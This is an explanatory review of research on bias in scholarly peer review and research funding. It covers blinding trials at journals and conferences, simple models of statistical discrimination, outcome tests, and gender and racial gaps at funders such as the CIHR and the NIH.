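Hiding the names did not change the gap between men's and women's papers. Women's papers did as well as men's or slightly better in both halves of the trial.

Researchers were more willing to review a paper when its authors' names were hidden, which shortened the average time to a decision by about three and a half days. Fox had worried that hiding the names would make them less willing. Huber and colleagues had found that Vernon Smith's name attracted reviewers to a finance paper, but Smith has a Nobel prize, so that result may not apply to most ecologists.

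Hilda Bastian, who has held editorial roles at several medical journals, examined the trial's data in *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* (PLOS Blogs). She could not find an analysis plan written before the results came in. Such a plan would have limited the researchers' freedom to choose among possible comparisons. She also found no explanation for why the trial ran for three years when the journal had announced two. All three researchers were editors of the journal, which also published their paper, and the team had no statistician.

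Her most specific complaint is about the outcome the trial measured. After the first round of reviews, an editor could invite a revision, reject the paper but allow a new version, or reject it outright. In their main analyses, Fox and his colleagues counted both of the first two decisions as success. Authors would see them as very different, since the journal eventually publishes nearly all papers invited for revision but only "many" of those rejected with a new version allowed. One of the results on prestige was statistically significant when the two decisions were combined, but not for invitations to revise alone. The trial also stopped at this stage, so it provides no estimate of how hiding names affects the chance of publication.

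Bastian still thinks hiding the names probably reduced prestige bias in the first round, but she is less sure by how much. Her point about the combined categories does not apply to the reviewers' ratings, which showed the same advantage for richer countries.

The editors knew the authors' names throughout. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors are biased too*, reanalyzed the data and found that editors were more likely to invite resubmission of a high-scoring paper if its first author was a man from a country with a very high development index. They recommend hiding the names from editors too. High scores were not randomly assigned, so this finding depends on how well the team controlled for quality, and reviewers' ratings are as noisy a measure of quality in ecology as in computer science.

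Most earlier trials found no effect. Bastian lists ten, seven of them in medicine, and *Functional Ecology*'s is the only large one that found a substantial benefit from hiding names. Many of the medical trials were small or mainly tested whether blinding produces better reviews. One of them, at a pediatrics journal, even found the opposite of a bias toward established authors. Largent and Snodgrass report that authors with more publications got better scores from reviewers who could not see their names, but not from those who could. The trial's researchers took this to mean that experienced authors wrote better papers and that knowing the names had distorted the other reviewers' judgment.

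### A conference where every submission got both kinds of review

In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac and colleagues (2025) collected both single-blind and double-blind reviews for each of 530 submissions to an academic conference. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were top-rated under both kinds of review.

Most of this disagreement may be noise unrelated to authors' names. Tomkins and colleagues report that when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers through two parallel committees with the same rules, the results implied that a repeat of the process would again accept 38 to 64% of the accepted papers. Pleskac and colleagues also attribute part of the low overlap to noise.

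Showing reviewers the authors' names had mixed effects. Reviewers who saw the names favored submissions with more senior coauthors, as status bias would predict, but also favored first authors who were PhD students or research scientists. Compared with double-blind reviewers, they rated Asian first authors lower relative to white ones. Male first authors got slightly higher ratings under both systems, and their advantage was larger when the names were hidden. But a larger share of men among the coauthors was associated with lower ratings in double-blind than in single-blind review. With so many comparisons and only 530 submissions, some of these results may be flukes. Hiding the names did not remove every disparity, and it could not have removed those that reflect differences in the submissions.

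This trial also did more than the others to check whether seeing authors' names made reviewers more accurate. Single-blind and double-blind ratings were about equally good at predicting which submissions would later be published and how judges would rate the posters. Neither predicted the quality of the talks or their attendance. The talks are a weak test because only accepted submissions, which had all scored well, became talks. Publication is a better test. Later journal reviewers may also have seen the authors' names, so if names swayed both sets of reviewers, the single-blind ratings should have predicted publication better. They had little or no advantage.

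### Before and after a switch

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference on artificial intelligence, switched from single-blind to double-blind review for all papers at once in 2018. *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022), by Mengyi Sun and two colleagues, compares reviews from before and after the change, using 5,027 papers. Ratings fell for the most-cited third of research groups, but their acceptance rate changed little because many of their papers were well above the acceptance threshold. The least-cited third did not benefit. As in ecology, showing names seems to have raised ratings for some authors without lowering them for the rest.

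Reviewers of the same paper also disagreed more after the switch, perhaps because they had previously agreed partly out of respect for the same authors.

In 2020, ICLR replaced its ten-point rating scale with a four-point one, and the advantage of the most prestigious groups shrank about four times as much as it had with blinding. Sun suggests that a scale with fewer points gives reviewers less room to express a slight preference, or that reviewers are reluctant to give an unknown author a perfect ten.

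These changes were not randomly assigned, and the field was growing fast, so anything else that changed around 2018 or 2020, such as who submitted papers and who reviewed them, could have contributed. The result of such a comparison can also depend on the statistical test. After the database conference SIGMOD adopted double-blind review in 2001, one team found no effect on senior authors' success, but another researcher applied a different test to the same data and concluded that there was one.

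### How reviewers find out who wrote a paper

Double-blind review often fails to keep authors' identities secret. Largent and Snodgrass collected studies from many fields and found that the names stayed hidden from 53 to 79% of reviewers. At the *American Economic Review*, referees correctly identified 45.6% of the authors whose names the journal had removed. In the ecology trial, about 60% of the reviewers not told the names knew or suspected who the authors were, and about 90% of those reviewers were at least partly right.

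Authors give themselves away in several ways:

- **Carelessness.** At two radiology journals with double-blind review, 34% of manuscripts contained information that could reveal the authors or their institution, such as initials in the text or a hospital's name in a figure.
- **Self-citation.** Researchers tend to cite their own work. In 2003, Hill and Provost wrote a program that used nothing but a physics paper's citations and identified its authors about 45% of the time. For authors with at least 100 earlier papers, it succeeded more than 80% of the time.
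- **Early versions online.** In a 2011 study of 32 economics manuscripts, participants with a search engine needed about half a minute to find the author of a working paper and at most about a minute for a conference paper.
- **The subject itself.** Ecologists told Fox that they had recognized authors by their study site, species or methods. Few said that they had seen the paper as a preprint, a version posted online before review.

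Some conferences rely on reviewers' restraint. NeurIPS allowed authors to post preprints in 2016 and asked reviewers not to go looking for them.

The measured effect of blinding is smaller when some reviewers work out who the authors are. If half the reviewers in the double-blind group do so, and then behave just as they would have with the names shown, the trial will measure only half the difference that complete secrecy would make. The smaller figure is the useful one for a journal deciding on a policy, since its own reviewers will guess too, but it underestimates how much names influence reviewers.

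Hiding names probably also fails most often for the authors who have the most to gain from being recognized. In a trial at five medical journals, reviewers were more likely to identify authors they already knew, and Hill and Provost's program was best at identifying prolific ones.

Letting authors choose whether to hide their names makes this worse. *Nature* began offering optional double-blind review in 2015, but in Fox's experience authors from high-income countries are the least likely to ask for it. If they leave their names visible, they keep the advantage that the policy is meant to remove. The British Ecological Society decided to make double-blind review compulsory at its journals.

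### What funders have changed

Hiding names is harder for a funder, which needs to know whether applicants can do what they propose. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates observing time on NASA's Hubble telescope, began hiding names in 2018, after years in which proposals led by men had succeeded more often than those led by women. Its panels rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them. They then see a description of each team, which they may use to reject a team that lacks the necessary skills but not to move a proposal up the list. NASA calls this dual-anonymous review and later extended it to other telescopes and some of its research grants. In the first round under the new rules, women did slightly better than men, but the institute changed the rules for everyone at once, so there was no control group, and a single round involves few successful proposals.

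The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, still shows reviewers the applicants' names but has changed the scoring. Reviewers used to give separate scores from 1 to 9 for a project's significance, investigators, innovation, approach and research environment. For most research project grant applications due on or after January 25, 2025, they score only the importance of the research and its rigor and feasibility. They record whether the investigators' expertise and the institution's resources are sufficient, and explain any shortcoming, but don't score them.

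This removes the separate reward for a famous laboratory, but reviewers still know whose proposal they are reading and still consider the investigators and institution when they give it an overall score. NIH had earlier tested removing applicants' identities in an experiment on racial bias. It introduced the new framework without a randomized comparison, so any estimate of the framework's effect will have to come from funding records before and after the change.

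## Whether trusting well-known authors is prejudice or sound inference

Reviewers who favor well-known authors may be prejudiced, or they may be treating a good record as evidence about work that is hard to judge, as the committee that read Lord Rayleigh's paper did. Economists have worked out how much weight such evidence deserves and how to check whether people give it too much.

### What a name is worth

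Suppose that the quality of a group's papers follows a bell curve with mean m and variance t, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. A reviewer who reads one of these papers forms an impression of it, which economists call a signal. The signal equals the paper's true quality plus a random error with variance s. The reviewer's best estimate of the quality is then:

estimate = (t × signal + s × m) / (t + s)

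This is a weighted average of the signal and the group's mean. The harder the papers are to judge, the larger s is and the closer the estimate moves to the group's mean.

Take t = 1 and s = 2. Two reviewers' signals about papers from the same group would then have a correlation of t/(t + s), or 0.33, not far from the 0.38 at the WSDM conference. Suppose also that papers by well-known authors have a mean quality of 5.5 and papers by unknown authors a mean of 5.0. A reviewer reads one paper from each group and gets a signal of 6 from both. The best estimates are:

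- well-known author: (1 × 6 + 2 × 5.5) / 3 = 5.67
- unknown author: (1 × 6 + 2 × 5.0) / 3 = 5.33

The reviewer has nothing against unknown authors and has made no error of reasoning, but rates the papers a third of a point apart. If the journal accepts papers with an estimate of at least 5.5, it will accept only the well-known author's. A well-known author needs a signal of 5.5 to be accepted, and an unknown author needs 6.5.

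These estimates are right on average for each group, but they put unknown authors who write good papers at a disadvantage. If two papers both have a true quality of 6, the reviewer will on average rate the unknown author's paper 5.33 and the well-known author's 5.67. This is still a bias when a review is supposed to judge only the paper, even though the reviewer's beliefs are accurate.

### Other reasons for favoring a name

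Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, calls this reasoning accurate statistical discrimination and separates it from three other reasons for favoring some authors. In inaccurate statistical discrimination, the reviewer reasons the same way but from false beliefs. Someone who thinks the two groups differ by a full point, when the real difference is half a point, will rate the papers 0.67 points apart instead of 0.33. A reviewer may also have other aims, such as filling a conference with lively speakers or helping an author who needs the exposure. Or the reviewer may dislike a group and mark its members down even when their papers seem just as good and the reviewer has no other aim. Economists call this animus, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1950s.

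Why reviewers favor well-known authors matters when a journal is deciding whether to hide names. If reviewers' beliefs are accurate, hiding names removes useful evidence and could lead the journal to choose worse papers. If reviewers hold false beliefs or act on animus, hiding names should help it choose better ones. If reviewers have other aims, whether to hide names depends on whether the journal shares those aims.

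### Is reputation good evidence?

Some of the best evidence that reputation is informative comes from four leading economics journals. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, found that when referees rated papers equally, those by authors with many publications later got more citations. The authors' records therefore contained information that the referees' ratings did not include. The editors did not make full use of this information when deciding which papers to send back for revision, and discounted the citations of more prolific authors by up to 80%.

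Prolific authors might get more citations than their papers deserve. To check, Card and DellaVigna showed specialists matched pairs of papers and asked how many citations each should have relative to the other. The answers showed no sign that prolific authors were over-cited, but if the specialists recognized the authors, the esteem that attracts citations could also have influenced their answers. The published version, *What Do Editors Maximize?* (2020), reports that referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations and that editors followed them closely. Referees and editors at these journals seem to have favored less prolific authors, the opposite of status bias.

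Even where reputation is good evidence, a review process can easily count it too often. Suppose that three reviewers each get a signal of 6 from both papers in the earlier example. If each adjusts for the author's reputation and the editor averages their estimates, the papers still end up 0.33 points apart. But three independent readings are better evidence than one, so the names should now matter less. The average of three signals has an error variance of only 2/3. An editor who averaged the signals first and then adjusted once would get:

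- well-known author: (1 × 6 + 2/3 × 5.5) / (1 + 2/3) = 5.8
- unknown author: (1 × 6 + 2/3 × 5.0) / (1 + 2/3) = 5.6

The justified gap is therefore 0.2 points. If the editor mistakes the reviewers' adjusted estimates for raw signals and adjusts them again, the gap grows to 0.4 points.

Reputation can also reinforce itself, as Merton's Matthew effect implies. Suppose the two groups are equally good, both with a mean of 5.25, but reviewers still believe the means are 5.5 and 5.0. With a bar of 5.5, they will accept about 44% of the well-known authors' papers and 24% of the unknown authors'. A reviewer who then compares the two groups' publication lists will find apparent support for the original belief.

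Rejection can also have unequal effects. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) followed 1,149 papers that appeared elsewhere after the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected them. Papers without an author at a top-25 computer science institution ended up in somewhat less prestigious venues, even after the team accounted for how much the authors had revised them.

Finally, an organization may forbid reviewers to use reputation even when it is accurate. When reviewers use it, an unknown author's excellent paper is judged less favorably because other unknown authors have written weaker ones, which the author can't control. A conference that adopts double-blind review gives up whatever reviewers could learn from the names in order to avoid this.

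### Benchmark tests and outcome tests

To check whether a group is held to a higher standard, researchers can start by comparing its acceptance rate with those of other groups, usually after adjusting for relevant differences. This comparison, called a benchmark test, can give the wrong answer if the decision-maker knew something important that the researchers did not.

Becker proposed looking at what happened after the decision instead. In the example of two equally good groups, accepted papers by unknown authors would average about 6.0 in quality, against 5.8 for those by well-known authors, because the unknown authors were held to a higher standard. Researchers using an outcome test look for this kind of difference, often with citations as a rough measure of quality. Card and three colleagues have used the test on women's papers in economics, and Li has used it on grant reviewers whose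 closeness to an applicant's work may bring both bias and expertise.

Outcome tests also have a well-known flaw. Suppose a journal accepts every paper with at least a 50% chance of becoming influential, whoever wrote it, and three groups submit 100 papers each.

| Group | Papers with a 90% chance | Papers with a 60% chance | Papers with a 30% chance | Papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that become influential |
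|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 75% |
| B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 66% |
| C | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 82.5% |

Suppose a journal holds two groups of researchers to the same bar, but group A has more papers far above it. Those papers raise the average performance of group A's accepted papers, so an outcome test would suggest that the journal was harder on group A, even though the average doesn't show where the bar is. A benchmark test would wrongly suggest that the journal was harder on group B. Economists call the flaw in the outcome test the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) shows that it can mislead researchers working with real data.

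In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) recommend using both tests and concluding that a group faced a higher bar only if it had a lower acceptance rate and better outcomes. The tests disagree for groups A and B, so the combined test correctly indicates no higher bar for either. Gaebler and Goel proved that the combined test is reliable if one group's share of the papers either keeps rising or keeps falling as estimated quality rises. Groups A and C don't meet this condition, because group C has 75% of the papers with a 30% chance, 20% of those with a 60% chance and 43% of those with a 90% chance. Group C also has a lower acceptance rate and better outcomes than group A, so the combined test would wrongly indicate that group C faced a higher bar. This can happen when good papers are easier to tell from bad ones in one group than in the other. The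 condition held approximately in the data Gaebler and Goel examined on loans, law students, bail and police searches, but they did not check it for peer review.

### A neuroscience conference, five years later

Uchida avoided some of these problems by collecting reviews with and without names for the same work, then following every submission, including the rejected ones. The trial took place at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational neuroscience. Applicants send a title, a 300-word description and a two-page summary, and reviewers score these from 1 to 10 without seeing the full paper. For the 2020 conference, Uchida randomly chose which of the 245 reviewers would see the authors' names, and gave each of the 657 submissions two reviewers who saw the names and two who didn't. Those who saw the names weren't shown affiliations, so they had to know or guess where an author worked. The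 trial's registry entry, *Uncovering Discrimination in Academia* (2019), listed the scores as the main outcome before the reviewing ended.

| Applicant | Average score, names shown | Average score, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| At a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| At a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding the names reduced the gap between students and other applicants by about two thirds, and the gap between institutions by about one third. As in the ecology trial, favored authors' scores fell and the others' hardly changed. But after correction for testing several traits at once, the p-values are 0.07 for the change in the student gap and 0.18 for the change in the institution gap, so chance remains a possible explanation, especially for institutions. The results for men and women were too imprecise to show whether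 names mattered. Pleskac and colleagues, however, had found that PhD students did better when reviewers saw names.

Cosyne accepts the submissions with the highest scores, about 61% of them that year. Students' acceptance rate would have been 12 percentage points below that of comparable applicants if the conference had used only the single-blind scores, and one point below if it had used only the double-blind scores. The gap between institutions would have been 17 or 18 points with either set of scores, because the names mostly helped applicants who were already well above the cut-off. At a 30% acceptance rate, hiding the names would have cut that gap from 17 points to 7.

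Five years later, 55% of the submissions had been published and 71% had at least one citation. Single-blind and double-blind scores predicted the submissions' citation ranking equally well. Uchida could rule out a loss of more than about five citations per accepted paper if the conference had chosen by double-blind scores. Pleskac and colleagues had likewise found that authors' names did little or nothing to help reviewers predict later publication.

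This is a problem for the view that reviewers were simply using evidence well, because good use of the names should have made their scores more accurate. Any advantage well-known authors have in attracting citations should also have helped the reviewers who saw names. However, the average submission had only about 26 citations, so a loss of five would not be trivial, and the names may have helped too little for the study to detect.

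### Why the names mattered

In late 2024, Uchida ran a second experiment at Cosyne to find out what reviewers were thinking. The conference had hidden all names since 2020, so it asked reviewers to score two extra submissions with the names shown. The reviewers also predicted each submission's citations and chances of publication. They then rated how engaging the talk would be and how much the author and the conference would gain from it.

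Uchida used the double-blind scores to measure the content of each submission and compared applicants whose submissions had equally good content. The remaining gap in single-blind scores has four parts:

gap = a × (difference in actual quality) + a × (difference in believed quality − difference in actual quality) + b × (difference in other aims) + remainder

Here a and b are the weights reviewers gave to quality and to their other aims. The second experiment supplied a separate weight for each measure of quality and each aim. The table adds the part of the gap that comes from the content itself. A minus sign means a lower score for students or for applicants from lower-ranked institutions. The totals are slightly smaller than the raw gaps because they adjust for the applicant's other traits.

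| Source of the gap, in points | Students | Lower-ranked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Accurate beliefs about quality | +0.08 | about 0 |
| Inaccurate beliefs about quality | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Other aims | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Remainder, including animus | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Total | −0.45 | −0.73 |

Students lost points mainly because reviewers expected them to give duller talks. The conference had asked reviewers to judge significance, originality, clarity and relevance, not speaking ability, although organizers could reasonably decide that speaking ability matters. Reviewers also seem to have been too pessimistic about students' papers. They expected these papers to get five fewer citations than comparable work by other applicants, but the real difference in the first experiment was about half a citation. This part of the estimate is imprecise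 and could be due to chance.

For institutions, the largest part of the gap came from the submissions themselves. Papers from lower-ranked institutions got 12 fewer citations on average, but the difference shrank to about two when Uchida compared submissions with equally good content. The institution therefore predicted quality, but added little to what reviewers could already see in the submission. The rest of the gap, which neither beliefs about quality nor the other aims explain, could reflect animus or a plain liking for top institutions. But it could also reflect aims that the survey left out, and it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

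The method may also be too strict about which beliefs count as accurate. It uses each submission's two double-blind scores to correct for reviewers' random errors, so it tests whether a name adds information beyond what reviewers in general can see in the submission. But a single reviewer can misread a submission, and so, as in the model, has some reason to rely on the name. Some of what the table counts as inaccurate belief could therefore be sound reasoning from one noisy reading.

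### Borderline papers at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews and reveals who wrote the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones, so researchers can apply an outcome test to both. From the conference's 31,711 submissions between 2019 and 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues selected 10,416 borderline papers, whose average scores gave them a roughly even chance of acceptance. The scores did not settle these cases, so the area chairs had to use their judgment. Reviewing was double-blind throughout.

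Among papers with equal scores, those without an author at a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 percentage points lower in one half of the data and 1.6 points lower in the other. Information on institutions was available only from 2021. The reviewers' scores showed no clear gap, so the difference seems to have arisen when the area chairs made their decisions. It may be due to chance, because when the team shuffled the institution labels among papers from the same year, gaps at least as large appeared 27% of the time. As planned in advance, the team then repeated the analysis on 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026. The gap there was 2.8 points, and only about 3% of the shuffles produced one at least as large.

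Almost all of the gap in the earlier years came from papers that the authors had posted as preprints before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points for these papers and 0.2 for the rest. An area chair could have learned who wrote a paper by coming across the preprint, without breaking any rule. But authors decide whether to post a preprint, so the two sets of papers may differ in other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues also had no evidence that any particular area chair had seen a preprint.

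Two other studies of ICLR did not find this effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, matched 1,585 borderline papers from higher-ranked institutions with papers of nearly the same scores, year and topic from lower-ranked ones. Area chairs accepted 51.2% of the papers from higher-ranked institutions and 53.7% of the others (p = 0.05), a small difference in the opposite direction. They covered 2017 to 2022 and used the average rank of all the authors' institutions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues counted a paper as prestigious if it had at least one author at a top institution.

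Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 1,486 ICLR papers that had early preprints with similar papers that did not. In one analysis, before adjusting for quality, they found that early posting was associated with a rise in acceptance of about 2 percentage points for authors at top-10 institutions and 12 points for everyone else. These differences between groups were not statistically significant, but if preprints mainly helped prestigious authors, those authors should have seen the larger rise. The team looked at all papers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues looked only at borderline papers with equal scores.

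The gap also depends on which institutions count as prestigious. It nearly vanished when Ibrahim and colleagues used the top 10 instead of the top 25. Institutions ranked 11 to 25 had an advantage of 1.7 points over those outside the top 25, while the top 10 had an advantage of only 0.5. Authors just below the top also lost the most at the *American Economic Review* when their names were hidden, and the institution effect at Cosyne came mainly from institutions ranked 6 to 20. Each pattern is weak evidence alone, but together they suggest that the benefit of the doubt does not simply rise with prestige.

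Ibrahim and colleagues adapted Gaebler and Goel's combined test to see whether less prestigious authors faced a higher bar. If these authors did, their accepted papers should have done better afterwards than other accepted papers with the same scores. Their rejected papers should have done better too, because a higher bar excludes more good work. The team measured citations, two kinds of novelty, how far a paper displaced earlier work in later citations, and where rejected papers eventually appeared.

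Across 27 tests, which also covered authors' country and gender, no group had both a stable disadvantage in acceptance and better outcomes. Papers without an author at a top-25 institution got fewer citations than papers with the same scores that had one, whether ICLR had accepted or rejected them.

This counts against animus and exaggerated beliefs, since both would have raised the bar. The evidence is not decisive, because prestigious authors may attract more citations for equally good papers, which could hide a higher bar. The team adjusted for authors' earlier citations, but that may not remove the whole advantage.

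The result also cannot rule out accurate statistical discrimination. In the model, the journal accepted any paper with an estimated quality of at least 5.5, whoever wrote it. Papers that were barely accepted therefore had the same expected quality in both groups, so an outcome test would find no higher bar for either group, even though the unknown author needed a signal one point higher. At ICLR, an area chair who reasoned this way would be doing what double-blind review is meant to prevent, even if the reasoning were accurate.

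An experiment that controlled whether reviewers could identify the authors would help settle the question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest requiring preprints to be anonymous, and Elazar and colleagues call for a randomized trial of early posting. The Association for Computational Linguistics used to restrict preprints around the time of review to protect anonymity, but it dropped the restriction in January 2024 without waiting for such a trial.

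## What journal and funder records show about gender and race

Few organizations publish their reviews as ICLR does, but many journals and funders have let researchers study their files. These files cover tens or hundreds of thousands of real decisions, so researchers can detect small differences between groups and the stage at which they arise, but can seldom determine the cause. For example, *Is there a gender gap in chemical sciences scholarly communication?* reports gaps between men and women at chemistry journals but does not fully explain them.

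Differences between applicants can create a gap in success rates even when reviewers are unbiased. Suppose a funder supports 30% of proposals in one field and 10% in another, and treats men and women alike in both. If two thirds of the men and one third of the women apply in the first field, and the rest apply in the second, the funder will support 23% of men's proposals and 17% of women's. Differences in seniority or topic can have the same effect. Researchers can adjust for these differences only if the files record them. The files also omit work that people decided not to submit.

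### Women's manuscripts

In 2017, *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* described the evidence as mixed but "overwhelmingly in favor of systemic bias against women in article publishing". For example, a behavioral ecology journal accepted more papers with women as first authors after it adopted double-blind review in 2001, while there was no such rise at similar journals that kept their old policies. But this was a single journal, and the change was not randomized.

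A much larger study published in 2021 points the other way. Akst's *No Gender Bias in Peer Review* reports that the sociologist Flaminio Squazzoni and his colleagues worked with three big publishers to collect data on nearly 350,000 papers at 145 journals. They examined how editors chose referees, what the referees recommended and what the editors decided. In the life and social sciences, authors' gender did not affect how often journals accepted papers. *Peer review process unlikely to be primary cause* (2021) reports that in biomedicine, health and the physical sciences, journals accepted papers with many women authors at higher rates. Women submitted fewer manuscripts, so they would publish less even if every journal treated them fairly.

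Squazzoni's team did not try to measure the quality of the papers, and equal acceptance rates can hide a higher standard for women if women submit better papers. A critic at the blog Occam's Typewriter also objected that the team had left out key steps, presumably in part because it lacked the data.

There is some evidence that referees in economics hold women's papers to a higher standard. In an outcome test by Card and three colleagues, women's papers drew about a quarter more citations than men's papers that referees had assessed equally. Unless women's papers attract more citations than they deserve, the referees were undervaluing them. This result may not hold elsewhere, since a similar test at ICLR showed no sign of a higher standard for women.

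*Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals* (Fox and Paine, 2019) covers more than 23,000 manuscripts submitted to ecology journals between 2010 and 2015. Editors were equally likely to send papers for review whether the first author was a man or a woman. Reviewers then gave slightly lower scores to papers with women as first authors, and journals rejected them more often, though the difference varied by journal. Part of the difference seems to come from men and women having different authorship roles. The later trial at *Functional Ecology* found no such disadvantage.

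The records do not support a general claim that journals accept women's papers less often than men's. They are less clear on whether women have to write better papers to be accepted at the same rate.

Women may also have less influence over other people's papers. In *Gender bias in scholarly peer review*, Helmer, Schottdorf and colleagues (2017) found that women were underrepresented among 9,000 editors and 43,000 reviewers at the Frontiers journals, and that editors of both genders tended to choose reviewers of their own gender. *Who Agrees to Review a Manuscript in Ecology and Evolution?* (2026) found that the editor's gender affected whether men agreed to review at another journal. These results do not show that reviewers treated women's papers differently.

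### Judging the project or the person

In 2014, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), a federal funder, split its main grant scheme into two programs, which gave researchers an unusual chance to see when a gender gap appears. The quality of the proposed science made up 75% of the score in one program, while the applicant's leadership and expertise made up 75% in the other, called the Foundation program, according to *Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment* (2019).

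Holly Witteman and her colleagues analyzed about 24,000 grant applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (Unity Health Toronto, *Study suggests a gender gap in federal funding to scientists*, 2019). In the program where reviewers mainly judged the project, 12.9% of men and 12.1% of women succeeded. In the program where they mainly judged the applicant, the rates were 12.7% for men and 8.8% for women (the limbic, *Why female researchers are less successful in grant applications*). Women's success rate was therefore 94% of men's in the first program and 69% in the second.

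Witteman's team concluded that reviewers rated women less favorably as scientists but did not rate their research less favorably. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't show that the ratings were wrong. Women may have had shorter records of leadership because they had fewer opportunities earlier in their careers. CIHR also did not assign applicants to the programs at random, so the women who applied for Foundation grants may have differed from those who applied for project grants.

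The team advised funders to assess the science instead of the scientist, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant reviewers ‘biased’ against female scientists, study finds*. This would help even if women's records were shorter, because a funder that rewards past opportunities adds to the advantage of people who had them. CIHR instead began using gender quotas for the Foundation program. It also introduced unconscious bias training for its reviewers.

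At the US NIH, men and women no longer differ in their success rates for major research awards, according to Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*. Funding can still be unequally shared when success rates per application are equal. Nguyen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Gender, Racial, and Ethnic and Inequities in Receipt of Multiple National Institutes*, found that the number of scientists holding three or more NIH research grants tripled between 1991 and 2020. Women and Black scientists were underrepresented in this group, even after adjustment for career stage and degree. The number of grants a person holds also depends on how often they apply, so this finding alone is weak evidence about reviewers.

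### The racial gap at the NIH

The gap between Black and white applicants at the NIH is larger and has lasted longer. Most of the research concerns the R01, the agency's main grant for projects that scientists design themselves. In 2011, the economist Donna Ginther and her colleagues published the first major analysis, covering applications from 2000 to 2006. Only 1.4% of these came from Black scientists, according to *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*. Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, as did Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) in *NIH peer review*.

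| Applications | White applicants funded | Black applicants funded | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 (Ginther) | 29.3% | 16.1% | 55% |
| 2011–2015 (Hoppe and colleagues) | 17.7% | 10.7% | 60% |
| 2014–2016 (Erosheva and colleagues) | 18.5% | 10.2% | 55% |

The teams used somewhat different methods, so the small changes between periods mean little.

After Ginther's team adjusted for applicants' education, training, earlier grants, publications and employers, about 10 of the 13 percentage points remained. Ginther, Basner and colleagues (2018), in *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards*, used the lists of papers in 2,397 applicants' proposals and found that differences in these records explained more of the gap. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection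 of proposals*, estimated that publications and citations accounted for roughly half of it. However, scientists need money to do research, so a shorter publication list can itself result from earlier rejections.

### Where the gap arises

Three reviewers usually first score an R01 application separately. During the years these teams studied, a panel then discussed only about the better-scoring half and gave those applications final scores. The NIH's institutes, each responsible for an area such as cancer or aging, used the final scores to decide which applications to fund.

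Hoppe and colleagues followed 157,549 applications through these stages. Panels discussed 57.4% of white scientists' applications and 44.0% of Black scientists'. Given the award rates, the NIH funded about 31% of the discussed applications from white scientists and 24% of those from Black scientists. If panels had discussed Black scientists' applications as often as white scientists', and the NIH had still funded 24% of those discussed, the overall award rate for Black scientists would have been 14.0% instead of 10.7%, closing almost half of the gap. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the extra applications had worse initial scores.

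The institutes did not seem to add to the gap, since they funded Black and white scientists' applications at similar rates when the scores were similar. Black scientists were less likely to revise and resubmit a rejected application, but this difference disappeared among applicants with similar scores.

Hoppe and colleagues then used software to sort the applications into 150 topics by their wording. Award rates ranged from 7.5% for a topic on fertility and the ovary to 28.7% for one on the sense of smell. Eight topics, many about health disparities or work with patients, accounted for 37.5% of Black scientists' applications, and six of them had below-average award rates. Among applications that reached discussion, topic explained 21% of the racial gap in awards that remained after adjustment for other differences. Topic had little effect on which applications panels discussed, so it must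 explain a smaller share of the whole gap.

The team suspected that reviewers found some topics less exciting. One of its members, Michael Lauer, later led a reanalysis that pointed to a different cause. Reviewers scored the topics that Black scientists favored about as well as others, but applications on those topics more often went to institutes that could fund few proposals. Nakamura and colleagues note that institutes' award rates range from about 10% to nearly 30%. As in the invented example of two fields, the NIH as a whole could show a gap even if each institute treated its own applicants alike.

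Erosheva and colleagues looked more closely at the initial scores, which run from 1 (best) to 9. They compared 890 applications from Black scientists with 1,676 from white scientists, matched on gender, career stage, type of degree, broad research area, and whether the application was new or a resubmission. The scientists' institutions also had similar NIH funding. In this matched sample, the award rates were 11.6% for Black scientists and 15.4% for white scientists, less than half the gap between unmatched applicants. Black scientists' overall scores were still worse by 0.47 points, or 0.35 after further adjustment. A difference of this size could easily affect funding, since a change of 0.3 points would drop a typical application from the 15th percentile to the 20th.

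Reviewers also scored the five criteria that the NIH used until its 2025 reform, and Black applicants received worse scores on all five. The gap was largest on approach, which covers the methods and analysis. Once the team accounted for the criterion scores, the difference in overall scores shrank to 0.01 points. The team had suspected that reviewers might turn similar criterion scores into worse overall scores for Black applicants, but found almost no sign of this.

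A reviewer who already has a general impression of a proposal can choose criterion scores to match it, so these scores don't establish that reviewers had specific scientific objections to Black applicants' proposals. Prejudice, weaker methods and a less fashionable subject could all lower the approach score.

### Experiments with names changed or removed

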